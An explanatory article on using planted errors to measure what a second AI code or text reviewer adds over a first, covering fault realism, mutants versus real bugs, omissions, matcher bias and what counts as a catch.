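# Seeded-fault experiments for measuring what a second AI checker adds

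## What planting errors can show about two AI checkers

A seeded-fault experiment measures how well reviewers find errors. The experimenter puts known errors into a piece of work, tells the reviewers nothing about them, and counts how many each reviewer finds. The method dates from the 1970s, when the reviewers were programmers. Today they can also be AI models that check the work of other AI models. The practical question is whether a second AI checker (a model together with its prompt, tools and settings) is worth its cost after a first has passed a code change, a document or an answer.

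Software companies already sell reviews by a second AI model. In April, GitHub (2026) introduced a feature in its Copilot coding assistant that has a model from a different AI family review the first model's plans and work. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), the median Copilot review costs $0.19 with four AI reviewers and $7.90 with eight reviewers drawn from three models. GitHub also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 219 proposed code changes, with a budget of $3 per review. Together, the two models caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup.

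That comparison is useful, but it depends on a list of known bugs. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes GitHub's list as drawn from several sources. If every source overlooked a bug, that bug isn't on the list, and neither model loses a point for missing it.

### Why everyday use cannot settle the question

Ordinary use provides some evidence of what a second checker adds. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the software developer paddo (2026) went through five weeks of logs and found 51 reviews in which a second model looked at a code change after Anthropic's Claude had reviewed it. The second model found at least one serious bug in 29 of these reviews, and 44 in total. paddo calls the figures "a signal, not a benchmark". That caution is justified, because 12 of the 29 reviews came from one large change and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews.

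Even if the numbers were accurate, they would lack the count that matters most, which is how many serious bugs both models missed. The log would look the same whether they missed five, in which case the second model caught nearly everything the first had left, or four hundred, in which case it caught very little of it. Harvey Mudd College's course note *Testing and Bug Discovery* explains that nobody can count the bugs that nobody has found, so testers need a stand-in that they can count.

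Comparing the checkers' reports with each other does not show which reported flaws are real or which flaws every checker missed. The security firm Echo had three models audit the same three open-source packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that 100 of the 121 potential issues were each flagged by only one model, and just one was flagged by all three. This may be a strong case for using several models, but Echo never tested the findings rated medium or low, and models that raise different false alarms disagree just as much as models that find different bugs. The 121 issues also exclude any flaw that all three models missed.

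Waiting for the missed bugs to surface works better, though it is slow and never finishes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) assembled 1,800 review tasks from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people found before the change went into the main code, and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. Bugs that nobody has noticed yet may be even harder for the AI to catch, and a test built from known bugs leaves them out. Such a test can also miss the kinds of bugs that AI finds, since *PROBE* (2026) found that coding agents turn up different bugs from the ones maintainers fix.

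The part left out can be large. Anthropic tested its models on 21 published bugs in four open-source projects, and the same runs turned up 316 other distinct bugs, fifteen for every one on the list, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports. (An AI judge did the verifying, so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

### How the experiment runs

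Planting errors avoids this problem because the experimenter has a complete list of them and can count the ones the checkers miss as well as the ones they find. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a small single-author preprint, reports the published experiment closest to the question of what a second checker adds, and it illustrates the steps well.

The experiment starts with a set of artifacts, the outputs the checkers will review. Song used 30, all written in Korean by one AI model: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts.

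The experimenter then plants seeded faults, which are errors put in on purpose. A natural fault is one that the artifact's author, human or AI, made unintentionally. The experimenter writes down each seeded fault when planting it, so that nobody can decide afterwards what the fault was. Song planted five per artifact, 150 in all, and recorded for each the location, the text before and after, the type of error, its severity, a description and the correct answer.

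Somebody other than the planter ought to confirm that the fault is one. Song did not arrange for this. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test built on flaws planted in the designs of published machine-learning experiments, shows how it can go: human reviewers see the original and the altered design side by side and choose the sounder one, and only then learn what the flaw was and rate it as valid, ambiguous or invalid. (A valid fault may still be unlike the errors that AI models really make, which is a harder problem.)

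Putting several faults in one artifact saves money because one review tests them all, but a glaring fault may draw attention away from a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) looked for this effect in scientific papers carrying four planted errors each. The detection rate for an error was 4.9 percentage points lower when the worst of the other errors was blatant than when it was merely clear. The 95% interval ran from 11.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher, so there may be no effect. Because every copy carried four errors, the comparison can't show whether an error is harder to detect when other errors are present than when it is alone.

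Some artifacts should be clean controls, which contain no seeded faults and have been verified as correct where possible. They measure false alarms, which are reports of errors that do not exist. Without them, a checker that objects to everything looks excellent. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers but did not measure false alarms. One model caught 66 of the errors while making 704 comments, about 70 per paper, and nobody knows how many of the remaining comments were right.

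Each checker then reviews every artifact, seeded and clean, in a separate session, without access to the other checker's report or the list of planted errors. Because the sessions are separate, the experimenter can treat either checker as the first when counting the results.

The last step is to compare the reports with the records. A matcher, which can be a rule, a program or a person, decides whether a report corresponds to a seeded fault. Song used a program that scores line numbers and shared words, and Litvak used a language model. Each seeded fault then falls into one of four groups: caught by both checkers, only the first, only the second, or neither.

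### One function, three faults

In an invented example of the sorting, an online shop has a function that returns the average value, in euros, of the last 30 days' orders. It leaves out refunded orders and returns zero if no orders remain.

```python
def average_order(orders, today):
    recent = [o for o in orders
              if (today - o.date).days <= 30 and not o.refunded]
    if not recent:
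        return 0
    return sum(o.total for o in recent) / len(recent) / 100
```

The experimenter removes three things. Without the test for an empty list, the function crashes when there are no orders. Without the condition on refunds, refunded orders count. And without the division by 100 the answer comes out in cents, because the shop stores its totals in cents, a fact that a checker can learn only by opening another file. Suppose checkers A and B review the altered function and the matcher returns this:

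| Seeded fault | Checker A | Checker B | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-list test removed | caught | caught | both |
| Refund condition removed | missed | caught | B only |
| Conversion to euros removed | missed | missed | neither |

An escape is a fault that a checker misses. A had two escapes, the refund fault and the missing conversion. Only B caught the refund fault, so it is a unique catch for B. Neither checker caught the missing conversion, so it is a joint escape. B's added catch rate is one half because it caught one of A's two escapes. Together the checkers caught two of the three faults, so their union recall is two thirds.

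Suppose that B also reports a fourth problem, that the function counts an order dated next week as recent because the number of days is negative and therefore below 30. B is right, but the experimenter did not plant this fault. It was already in the original function. A matcher that treats every unmatched report as a false alarm would penalize B for it, and the original function cannot serve as a clean control until somebody fixes it.

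Song's experiment gives the same four groups at a more useful size. The first checker was a fresh session of the model that had written the artifacts, the second was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and these are the counts from the first run of each:

| | GPT-5.4 caught | GPT-5.4 missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session caught | 35 | 21 |
| Fresh session missed | 29 | 65 |

The first checker missed 94 faults and the second caught 29 of those, an added catch rate of 31%. The other 65 were recorded as missed by both, a count that could not be obtained from paddo's log. Nobody audited Song's matcher by hand, so some of the 65 may be catches that it failed to recognise. The 31% alone doesn't justify using a different model, because running the first checker again would also have caught some of the 94. A different checker has to beat that gain from repetition, which is called the second-run baseline.

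Adding more checkers leaves fewer errors that all of them miss, but some may remain. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions, where the paper lacked something it should have contained.

### From radar screens to remaining bugs

The idea of planting errors came to software from air defence. Operators of SAGE, the American radar network of the Cold War, watched screens for hours while almost nothing happened. To keep them alert, the system showed them artificial aircraft, and because it controlled when these appeared, it could also measure each operator's performance. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, at the start of the 1970s, Gerald Weinberg proposed doing the same to programmers. A machine would put random errors into a program and keep a record of them hidden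 from the programmer. He called this "bebugging" and wanted to use it to train, motivate and evaluate programmers, who would know that the program contained errors and that the errors were not their own. Weinberg admitted that artificial bugs resemble real bugs less closely than artificial aircraft resemble real aircraft.

Harlan Mills of IBM turned the planting into an estimate of how many bugs remain. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits him with the idea and traces the arithmetic to the counting of fish and other animals. Say the experimenter plants 20 faults, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with 30 natural faults. The reviewer found three quarters of the planted faults. If the same goes for the natural ones, then

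natural faults in all ≈ natural faults found × planted ÷ planted found = 30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40,

and about ten are still in the program. With small numbers the result jumps about. In the 1977 report's own example a program holds 100 errors, 20 of them marked, and a debugger finds 25. If five of the 25 carry a mark, the estimate is exactly 100; with four it is 125, and with six it is 83.

The larger weakness is the assumption that planted and natural faults are equally easy to find. If the reviewer finds three quarters of the planted faults and 30 natural ones, the method estimates 40 natural faults, with ten still to find. But if the reviewer found only half of the natural faults, there were 60, and 30 remain. The 1977 report states this assumption and gives a reason to doubt it, which is that errors range from those anyone would find at once to those that everyone finds hard to detect.

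It also describes a version that needs no planting. Two people debug the same program separately and compare lists, and the total number of errors is roughly the first person's count times the second's, divided by the number of errors on both lists. With AI checkers, this would allow measurement during everyday use, but the estimate comes out too low when both checkers miss the same hard errors, because the overlap is then too large for the formula. It comes out too high when the checkers look for different kinds of error. In Song's experiment, the checkers caught 56 and 64 faults, with 35 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 102. The checkers found 85 between them, which would leave 17 escapes. Song had planted 150 faults, and the matcher found 65 escapes.

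An experiment on two checkers can plant faults as Mills did without estimating how many natural faults remain. It only has to record which planted faults each checker catches. It still relies on an assumption similar to his, that a second checker that helps with planted faults will help about as much with natural ones.

### Mutation testing and fault injection

Two other techniques also put errors into software on purpose, and the names are easy to confuse. Mutation testing evaluates a test suite, the collection of automatic tests that comes with a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a plus turned into a minus, and runs the tests on every copy. If all the tests pass on an altered copy, the tests may have a gap. Nobody reviews the code, and no matcher interprets a written report. Budd (1980), a thesis on mutation testing, covers error seeding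 under a separate heading, among other metrics.

In engineering, fault injection usually means disturbing a system while it runs to learn whether it withstands the failure. The tester corrupts its memory, interferes with its network messages or short-circuits a contact on the board, then watches whether the system recovers. Nobody has to find the fault. However, Song and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* both use "injected" for seeded errors, so the word alone does not show which technique a paper means.

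## Making planted faults that behave like real ones

Planted faults may be a poor stand-in for natural ones. If they are easier to find, the first checker may miss too few to test the second. If a planted fault isn't really an error, two good checkers will both rightly accept it, and the experimenter will record two misses. Mahmud (2026) ran into both problems and measured them in *RTLReviewBench*, a test of AI models as reviewers of chip designs.

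### Four ways to make a fault

The function that averages a shop's orders can show the four ways. Here it is again, with the flaw over future dates repaired:

```python
def average_order(orders, today):
    recent = [o for o in orders
              if 0 <= (today - o.date).days <= 30 and not o.refunded]
    if not recent:
        return 0
    return sum(o.total for o in recent) / len(recent) / 100
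```

Each of the following four changes breaks the function. All are invented, including the recorded failure, which represents something an AI model wrote when asked for this function. The comments are for the reader, and a checker would not see them.

```python
# Mechanical edit: a program flips one comparison
              if 0 <= (today - o.date).days >= 30 and not o.refunded]

# Human edit: divides by the number of all orders
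    return sum(o.total for o in recent) / len(orders) / 100

# Edit written by a model: drops the cents from every order
    return sum(o.total // 100 for o in recent) / len(recent)

# Recorded failure: a model's own attempt at the function
def average_order(orders, today):
    totals = [o.total for o in orders
              if o.date.month == today.month and not o.refunded]
    return sum(totals) / len(totals) / 100 if totals else 0
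```

For a mechanical edit, a program applies a rule, such as swapping one comparison sign for another, wherever the rule fits. Software testers call the rules mutation operators and the altered copies mutants. Mutants take almost no labour to make. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) generated 11,379 mutants that compiled, all from one program of 5,905 lines. Experimenters also have excellent control over the faults, because the program records the exact change and anybody can repeat it. The weak point is realism. Hardly anyone would write `0 <= days >= 30`, and a checker may object to the line because it looks odd, without working out that the function now averages the old orders.

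A person can choose a more natural mistake. Dividing by `len(orders)` is an easy slip, and the answer stays right as long as every order is recent and there are no refunds, so a quick test may not reveal it. Choosing such a mistake takes time from someone who understands the code, and its realism depends on that person's judgement. Ten people invented faults for a widely used set of small test programs, mostly without knowing of each other's work, and tried to make them as realistic as possible. Andrews and colleagues found these faults harder to detect than real ones.

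A model can write plausible faults in bulk, but somebody has to check them. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) compared several methods of having models write mutants. About 78% of the mutants from the best method compiled. Some were duplicates, and a person had to decide whether a mutant that passed every test had changed the program's behaviour at all.

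Planted errors in prose need the same care. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, used standard editing rules to plant errors in explanations written by an AI model, then had a model and two people check the results. The people found the intended error in 95.8% of cases and an unintended one in 3.3%. Even a few unintended errors are a nuisance, because a checker that correctly reports one may get no credit for it.

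Recorded failures are the most realistic, since a person or model actually made the error, but they can also take the most work. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, started with 1,179 changes that developers of five Java programs had marked as bug fixes. Only 836 still compiled, 437 contained a fault that a test could reproduce, and 357 remained after the researchers separated the fixes from unrelated changes. They could then plant each fault by undoing its fix. Reproducing recorded faults may be harder still in deep learning. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an earlier attempt that could reproduce only 52% of the faults in curated collections.

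The experimenter also has less control over a recorded failure. In the invented example, the model took "the last 30 days" to mean the current calendar month, and its code also counts the same month of earlier years. Is that one fault or two? The record has to settle this before anybody scores a report. And like any list of known bugs, a collection of recorded failures leaves out the errors that nobody noticed. (Keeping just the failures that one checker missed would tilt the comparison towards the other.)

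### Real bugs and mutants in the same designs

Chip designers write circuits as code, often in a language called Verilog, and test the code in a simulator before the chip is manufactured. Mahmud assembled 114 pairs of Verilog modules, which are small, self-contained pieces of code. Each pair has a correct module and a buggy one for the same specification. In 97 pairs, the buggy module is a recorded wrong answer to a standard exercise. These answers came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of coding models, and Zhu and Ranawat collected them in *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (2026). In the other 17 pairs, an engineer inserted the bug by hand.

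The correct module had to pass its testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a module in the simulator and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The buggy module had to compile and then fail the testbench. Mahmud also dropped tasks whose specification was incomplete or contradicted the correct module, dropped items in which a hint or comment revealed the answer, and kept one pair per design. The final set contained 97 of the 274 recorded failures that Zhu and Ranawat had collected.

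The 12 reviewers were models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with Claude Haiku 5.5 counted twice, once with extended thinking and once without. Several, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, were old by 2026. Each reviewer saw the specification and one module at a time, never the pair, and answered "correct" or "buggy" with a short reason, or abstained. None could run the code. To catch a fault, a reviewer therefore had only to call the module "buggy", without pointing to the faulty line.

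The twelve reviewers each had 114 chances to catch a bug. Together they missed 59 out of 1,368, and Llama 3.3 made 30 of those misses. None of the other eleven missed more than four, though most of them rejected correct modules more often than that.

For 42 of the designs, Zhu and Ranawat had also made a mutant by changing one thing in the same correct module, such as swapping AND with OR or "equal" with "not equal". This let Mahmud compare real bugs with mutants in the same designs. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%).

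The 504 judgements come from 12 reviewers reading the same 42 modules, so one hard bug can account for several of the 28 misses. Mahmud's significance test pools all the judgements without allowing for this, so the result is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. However, the gap doesn't depend on one weak model. Without Llama 3.3, there are still 19 misses on real bugs and five on mutants, and ten of the 12 reviewers missed more real bugs than mutants.

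Mahmud's explanation is that a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. The correct modules also come from a public set of exercises that, as Mahmud notes, may be in the reviewers' training data, and that familiarity alone could make a changed symbol stand out.

Mutants also vary in difficulty. The reviewers made ten misses across the full set of 50 mutants, and six involved the operator that swaps the two outcomes of a conditional choice. They missed this kind of swap in 6 of 120 judgements, nearly the rate for real bugs, but never missed a swap of AND and OR in 132 judgements. Both outcomes of a conditional usually look reasonable, so the reviewer may have to work out which belongs where.

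The difference matters for measuring a second checker. On the 42 mutants, six of the 12 reviewers missed nothing. If one of those six had been the first checker, a second would have had nothing left to catch, and its added catch rate would have been undefined (zero divided by zero). On the real bugs, only Gemini 3.8 Flash missed nothing.

### The older dispute over mutants

Software testers, who are also short of real faults, have argued for decades over whether mutants can stand in for them.

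Andrews and colleagues made the best-known early case for mutants, using eight C programs. One, called Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real faults found during testing and use. The other seven contained only faults that the ten inventors had made by hand. For each program, the researchers drew 5,000 random collections of 100 tests and compared the share of mutants each collection detected with the share of faults it detected. The two shares were similar on Space, but on the other programs the hand-made faults were harder to detect than the mutants. The researchers concluded that mutants were a more trustworthy substitute for real faults than hand-made ones.

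All of that conclusion's evidence about real faults comes from one program. The hand-made faults were in other programs, none longer than 513 lines, so nobody compared hand-made and real faults in the same code.

Just and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 357 real faults and 230,000 mutants in 321,000 lines of code. They found that 73% of the real faults were coupled to a mutant, which roughly means that a test that exposes the fault also detects the mutant. Another 10% would have needed a new or stronger mutation operator. For the remaining 17%, no simple operator would have produced a coupled mutant, for instance because the repair had changed the algorithm. Sets of tests that detected more mutants tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers allowed for how much of the code the tests ran.

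In later work, how well mutants stand in for real faults depended more on the purpose and on the mutation operator. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) studied methods for deciding which tests to run first and concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults there. One possible reason is that mutants are spread more evenly through a program than real faults. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants from 31 operators with 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only about a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to any fault. An experimenter who picks mutants at random will therefore mostly plant changes that don't behave like any known bug. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) applies the same standard to models that write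 mutants, judging them partly by whether the tests that expose real bugs also detect the mutants.

All of this evidence concerns tests, which are unaffected by how the code looks. An AI checker reads the code, and two faults that make exactly the same tests fail can look completely different. One may be a single odd symbol and the other ten plausible lines that solve the wrong problem. So the success of mutants in comparing tests is weak support for using them to compare checkers that read code. Mahmud's 42 designs are a small sample, but they bear directly on reading.

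A difference in difficulty would not necessarily ruin an experiment on two checkers. Even if real bugs are harder than mutants for both models, the second might catch the same share of the first one's misses with real bugs as with mutants. An experimenter would most like to know whether this happens, but none of these studies measures it.

### Planted faults that turn out to be correct

Mahmud's collection originally had 120 pairs. Some of the supposedly buggy modules failed only one or two of a hundred or more testbench comparisons, which was suspicious. Mahmud checked these modules and those with unusual timing instructions, and found six that had the same logic as the correct version.

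Three of the six contained an explicit delay, an instruction that affects the simulation but not the circuit's logic. The delay made the output arrive too late for the testbench. The other three differed from the correct version only in the first instant of the simulation. One of those, which only copies its input to its output, failed 2 of 100 comparisons, and all 12 reviewers called it correct.

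These six modules were 5% of the set but accounted for 59 of the 118 recorded misses. They also created a false pattern. Most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which looked like a shared blind spot, but all those apparent misses came from the three modules with delays.

The effect on a two-checker table is easy to see with Claude Haiku 5.5 (without extended thinking) and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mahmud reports how many bugs each model missed and how many at least one of them missed, and the four groups follow from that by subtraction:

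| Buggy modules | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by both | 110 | 110 |
| Caught by Gemini only | 4 | 3 |
| Caught by Haiku only | 0 | 0 |
| Caught by neither | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 120 | 114 |

Before the audit there were six joint escapes. In five, the module was correct and both models had rightly accepted it. The sixth is a real bug, because the module resets without waiting for the rising edge of the clock and the specification says everything must happen on that edge. The audit also removed one of Gemini's unique catches, since the module Gemini had called buggy was correct.

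With Haiku as the first checker, Gemini's added catch rate was 4 out of 10 before the audit and 3 out of 4 after it. Four escapes are far too few to make 75% a reliable estimate, but the non-faults had made Gemini look less useful than it was and made the two models appear to share a weakness. Non-faults distort results most for good checkers, because these are the most likely to pass a correct module and they miss few real faults, so false escapes make up a larger share of their total.

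The problem extends beyond these six modules. Zhu and Ranawat had GPT-5.5 repair 79 buggy modules under each of two conditions. Of the 158 repaired modules, 47 failed in simulation, but a formal proof (a mathematical check that two circuits behave alike under stated starting conditions) showed that 39 of those 47 repairs were right. In *RTL-BenchMT* (2026), engineers examined exercises in several chip-design benchmarks. Roughly 5–10% of the exercises were ambiguous, and a large fraction of the exercises that models failed every time turned out to be flawed. Song's 65 joint escapes may include a few such cases, since only the planter had confirmed the faults.

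Most non-faults end up among the joint escapes, but an audit of those alone would miss any invalid fault that one checker happened to "catch". That fault would stay in the table as a unique catch, like the one Gemini got. Mahmud did the audit after the models had run, but says that the search started from how the modules behaved in the simulator, not from which models had missed them. Auditing every fault before any checker runs would be safer.

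### Omissions and other fault types

Some types of fault are much harder to find than others, so the mix an experimenter plants partly determines the result. Omissions are the clearest example. In Litvak's test, the only errors that every system missed were deletions, and Park and colleagues found much the same in a very different setting.

One study used 400 short moral scenarios, each with a picture and an AI model's step-by-step explanation of why the behaviour was acceptable or not. The researchers left some explanations clean. In others, they left out a necessary step, introduced a contradiction, or added an invented detail. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. Six AI models did a similar task.

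| Explanation | People who reported an error | AI models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Step left out | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

People also reported errors in 15.5% of the clean explanations, so some of the 39% were probably guesses. Park and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because readers can find a contradiction on the page, but to notice an omission they have to think of something that isn't there.

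The check's detection of omissions also varied between runs. Park and colleagues ran it five times on each of 50 explanations per type. It found every contradiction in every run, but it found omissions in 28% of runs and missed 58% of the omissions all five times.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how many omissions the checker caught. With a generic prompt, it caught 31%. A prompt that listed the types of error raised this to 79%, with the same rate of false alarms on clean explanations (20%). A prompt that asked specifically about omissions raised it to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The difficulty of detecting an omission therefore depends a great deal on whether the checker is told to look for one.

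These figures are uncertain because some of the omissions may not be faults. Writers often leave out steps that readers can supply, and Park and colleagues accept that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. If those participants were right, the explanation had no fault and belongs with Mahmud's six correct modules. Moral judgements about pictures are an especially unclear case, whereas deleting the test for an empty list from the shop's function is clearly a fault because it causes a crash.

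Leaving omissions out of an experiment would be worse than including some doubtful ones. Park and colleagues also looked at unaltered explanations, 200 scenarios for each of the six models, and found that omissions were the most common type of error, appearing in roughly 56–68% of the explanations. A model classified the errors, and two people agreed with it in 92% of the cases they reviewed. A set of planted faults containing only flipped signs and wrong numbers would miss the type that matters most there, and two checkers could both do very well on that set.

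### Checks before a fault goes in

The first step is to check that the edit changes what the artifact does, which isn't always obvious. *Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on mutation testing, has a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, `a` if `a < b` and otherwise `b`. Changing `<` to `<=` looks like a fault, but it only affects which number the function returns when the two are equal, so the output is the same. No program can decide in every case whether two versions behave alike, so experimenters usually run both on many inputs and keep the edit only if the outputs differ.

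That removes many candidates. In *VeriBugBench*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted mechanical edits in 45 chip-design projects and had a model extend each project's tests to expose more of them. Even then, on average only about 40% of a project's edits made a visible difference. Some of the rest may be real faults that the tests failed to reach. A harmless edit can also look like a fault, as the modules with delays show, so a difference in output needs checking if it is very small or appears only at the start.

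To count as a fault, a change in behaviour must also violate the requirement. Suppose the comparison in the shop's function becomes `< 30` instead of `<= 30`, so the function ignores orders from exactly 30 days ago. The description doesn't define "the last 30 days" precisely enough to show whether this is wrong, so a checker that accepts the change hasn't missed a fault. Comparing outputs with the original's can't settle the question, because the original may be wrong. In Mahmud's set, all 12 reviewers rightly rejected one supposedly correct module that passed the testbench but contradicted the specification. The person who confirms a fault should therefore be able to name the sentence in the requirement that it breaks.

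A checker may also find the fault from traces of the edit, such as a file name that hints at it, a comment that still describes the old behaviour, or a line in a different style from its neighbours. Mahmud removed file names and comments that hinted at the answer. A mechanical edit can itself reveal the fault, as in `0 <= days >= 30`. If only the requirement should reveal the fault, as with a wrong number of days, an easy test is to show a model the artifact without the requirement and ask it to find an altered line. If it picks the right one more often than chance, something other than the error is revealing the fault.

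Finally, the planted faults should be of types that occur in real outputs of the kind under review. Meng and colleagues derived their operators from 1,298 changes related to bug fixes in the histories of 300 Verilog projects. If developers had often fixed a bug by adding a missing assignment, the corresponding operator deletes an assignment. The 19 operators apply to kinds of code that account for about 95% of the detailed edits in those repairs, but the planted faults may not occur in the same proportions as real ones. The histories also record repairs to hardware projects, and a current AI model may make quite different mistakes. An experimenter studying AI-written tutorials would do better to collect a few dozen of them, have people find the errors, and count the types before planting anything.

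## What counts as a catch, and the cost of false alarms

Which faults each checker caught depends on what the experimenter counts as a catch. Rejecting the artifact may be enough, or the checker may also have to point to the right place or name the actual error.

Here is the shop's function with the refund condition removed:

```python
def average_order(orders, today):
    recent = [o for o in orders
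              if 0 <= (today - o.date).days <= 30]
    if not recent:
        return 0
    return sum(o.total for o in recent) / len(recent) / 100
```

Suppose a checker rejects the function and gives this reason: "Line 3 covers 31 days instead of 30, so `<= 30` should be `< 30`." The checker is right that the function is faulty and that the fault is on line 3, but it misses the planted error, which is that refunded orders now count. A programmer who follows the advice will change the date test and leave the planted error in place. *Defects4Log* (2025), a test built on defects in logging code, describes a real case of this kind, in which a model correctly flagged the severity level of a log message but gave the wrong reason.

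The right standard for a catch depends on what happens after a rejection. If a person then reviews the whole artifact, a bare rejection may be enough for them to find the fault. If a programmer or another AI model fixes only what the report describes, the checker has to name the error. An experimenter can record all three results, but the added catch rate is most trustworthy when a catch means naming the error, because a checker can get the other two right by luck.

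### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

In the chip-design test, Mahmud first counted any rejection of a buggy module as a catch, then examined the reviewer's reasons. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw the specification, both versions of the module and the failed simulation, but not the reviewer's identity. They decided whether each explanation identified the real defect, described one that didn't exist, or was too vague to tell. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. A person then checked all 50 explanations marked as false claims and agreed with 48 of the labels.

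Of the 1,309 correct rejections, 1,234 (94%) named the real defect. If a catch requires naming the defect, the other 75 count as misses, and the twelve reviewers' misses more than double, from 59 to 134. Those misses are what a second checker has to work on. Llama 3.3 70B did worst, rejecting 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explaining the defect in only 41% of them. Without Llama, the misses still rise from 29 to 67.

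One case shows how the definition of a catch affects a comparison of two checkers. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only one bug, which was in the module that resets without waiting for the clock. GPT-5.4 rejected that module, but it objected to a legal line elsewhere in the code and never mentioned the reset. With Gemini as the first checker and GPT-5.4 as the second, the added catch rate is one out of one if rejecting the module is enough, but zero out of one if the checker must name the error.

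Asking for explanations can also change the verdicts. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a buggy solution to each of more than 700 programming tasks. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a correction, the models misjudged more often, and they frequently rejected correct code. Both checkers should therefore get the same request. The experimenter also needs a rule for reviews that contradict themselves. In 15 of the responses in Mahmud's study, the explanation ended by contradicting the verdict. For example, Gemma 4 approved a module and then explained why it was buggy.

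### How an automatic matcher scores a report

People can judge a few dozen reviews by hand, but Song had 900, so a program did the matching. It compares each reported problem with each of the five errors planted in the artifact and awards points as follows:

- 3 points if the report and the record share a line number, or 1 point if they only have line numbers within five lines of each other.
- Up to 4 points for keywords. The program collects words of three or more characters from the record's description, planted text and correct answer, and multiplies the share of them that appears in the report by four.
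- 1 point if the checker chose the right type of error from a list of five.

If the highest score is at least 2, the report counts as catching the error with that score. A matching line number is therefore enough, even if the report misdescribes the error.

Suppose that the record of the missing refund condition has ten keywords. Four invented reports would score like this:

| Report | Line | Keywords | Type | Total | Matcher | Correct decision |
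|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Line 3 covers 31 days", wrong type | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | catch | escape |
| "Line 5 should not return zero", right type | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | catch | escape |
| Refunded orders count, no line number, three keywords, wrong type | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | escape | catch |
| The same problem described in another language, no line number, right type | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | escape | catch |

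The matcher gets all four cases wrong. They were chosen to be awkward, and nobody knows how common such cases were in the experiment. But the second shows that the rule is especially loose for short artifacts. The function has only six lines, so every line is within five of every other, and a report with the right type will pass whichever line it gives.

Song's artifacts and records are in Korean, but in the first run, 20 of the 30 reviews from the fresh session of the original model were in English, while GPT-5.4's were mostly in Korean. An English report could still earn points for the line, the type and any names it shared with the record. At least six of the fresh session's 56 recorded catches came from English reviews, because its ten other reviews could have supplied at most 50. But the tutorials and scripts are prose, and the prompt let a checker give a section instead of a line number.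 An English report that gave only a section would need to match a quarter of the record's keywords if it had the right type, and half if it didn't. The fresh session may therefore have also reported, in English, some of the 29 errors credited only to GPT-5.4. Song acknowledges that the matcher may undercount English reviews but did not measure by how much.

### When a matcher suits one checker's style

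This kind of bias can make a useless second checker look useful. Say that checkers A and B catch exactly the same 60 of 100 planted faults. B gives line numbers and the matcher recognises all its catches. A writes in flowing prose, and the matcher overlooks one in five. The results then show 48 catches for A and 60 for B, with 12 unique catches for B that are purely the matcher's doing. B's added catch rate appears to be 12 out of 52, or 23%, when it is really zero. (A matcher that treated both checkers equally would also create some false unique catches if it overlooked different reports from each.)

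Requiring a report to match on more criteria doesn't solve the problem. The matcher in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) accepts a report automatically only if the file, approximate lines and kind of problem all match. The complaint about 31 days could pass all three tests, because it is on the right line and both problems are logic errors. Doubtful cases go to a language model, which can award half a catch. That may suit an overall score, but half a catch doesn't fit any category in a table of faults caught by both checkers, one or neither.

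A language model can recognise the same error described in different words, which word matching often can't. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) compared automatic scoring methods with the decisions of experienced developers. Methods that relied on similar wording undercounted valid comments. A model that judged whether each comment identified the known bug reached an agreement of 0.67 with the developers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), agreement on 100 reviews ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 across all pairs of people and models.

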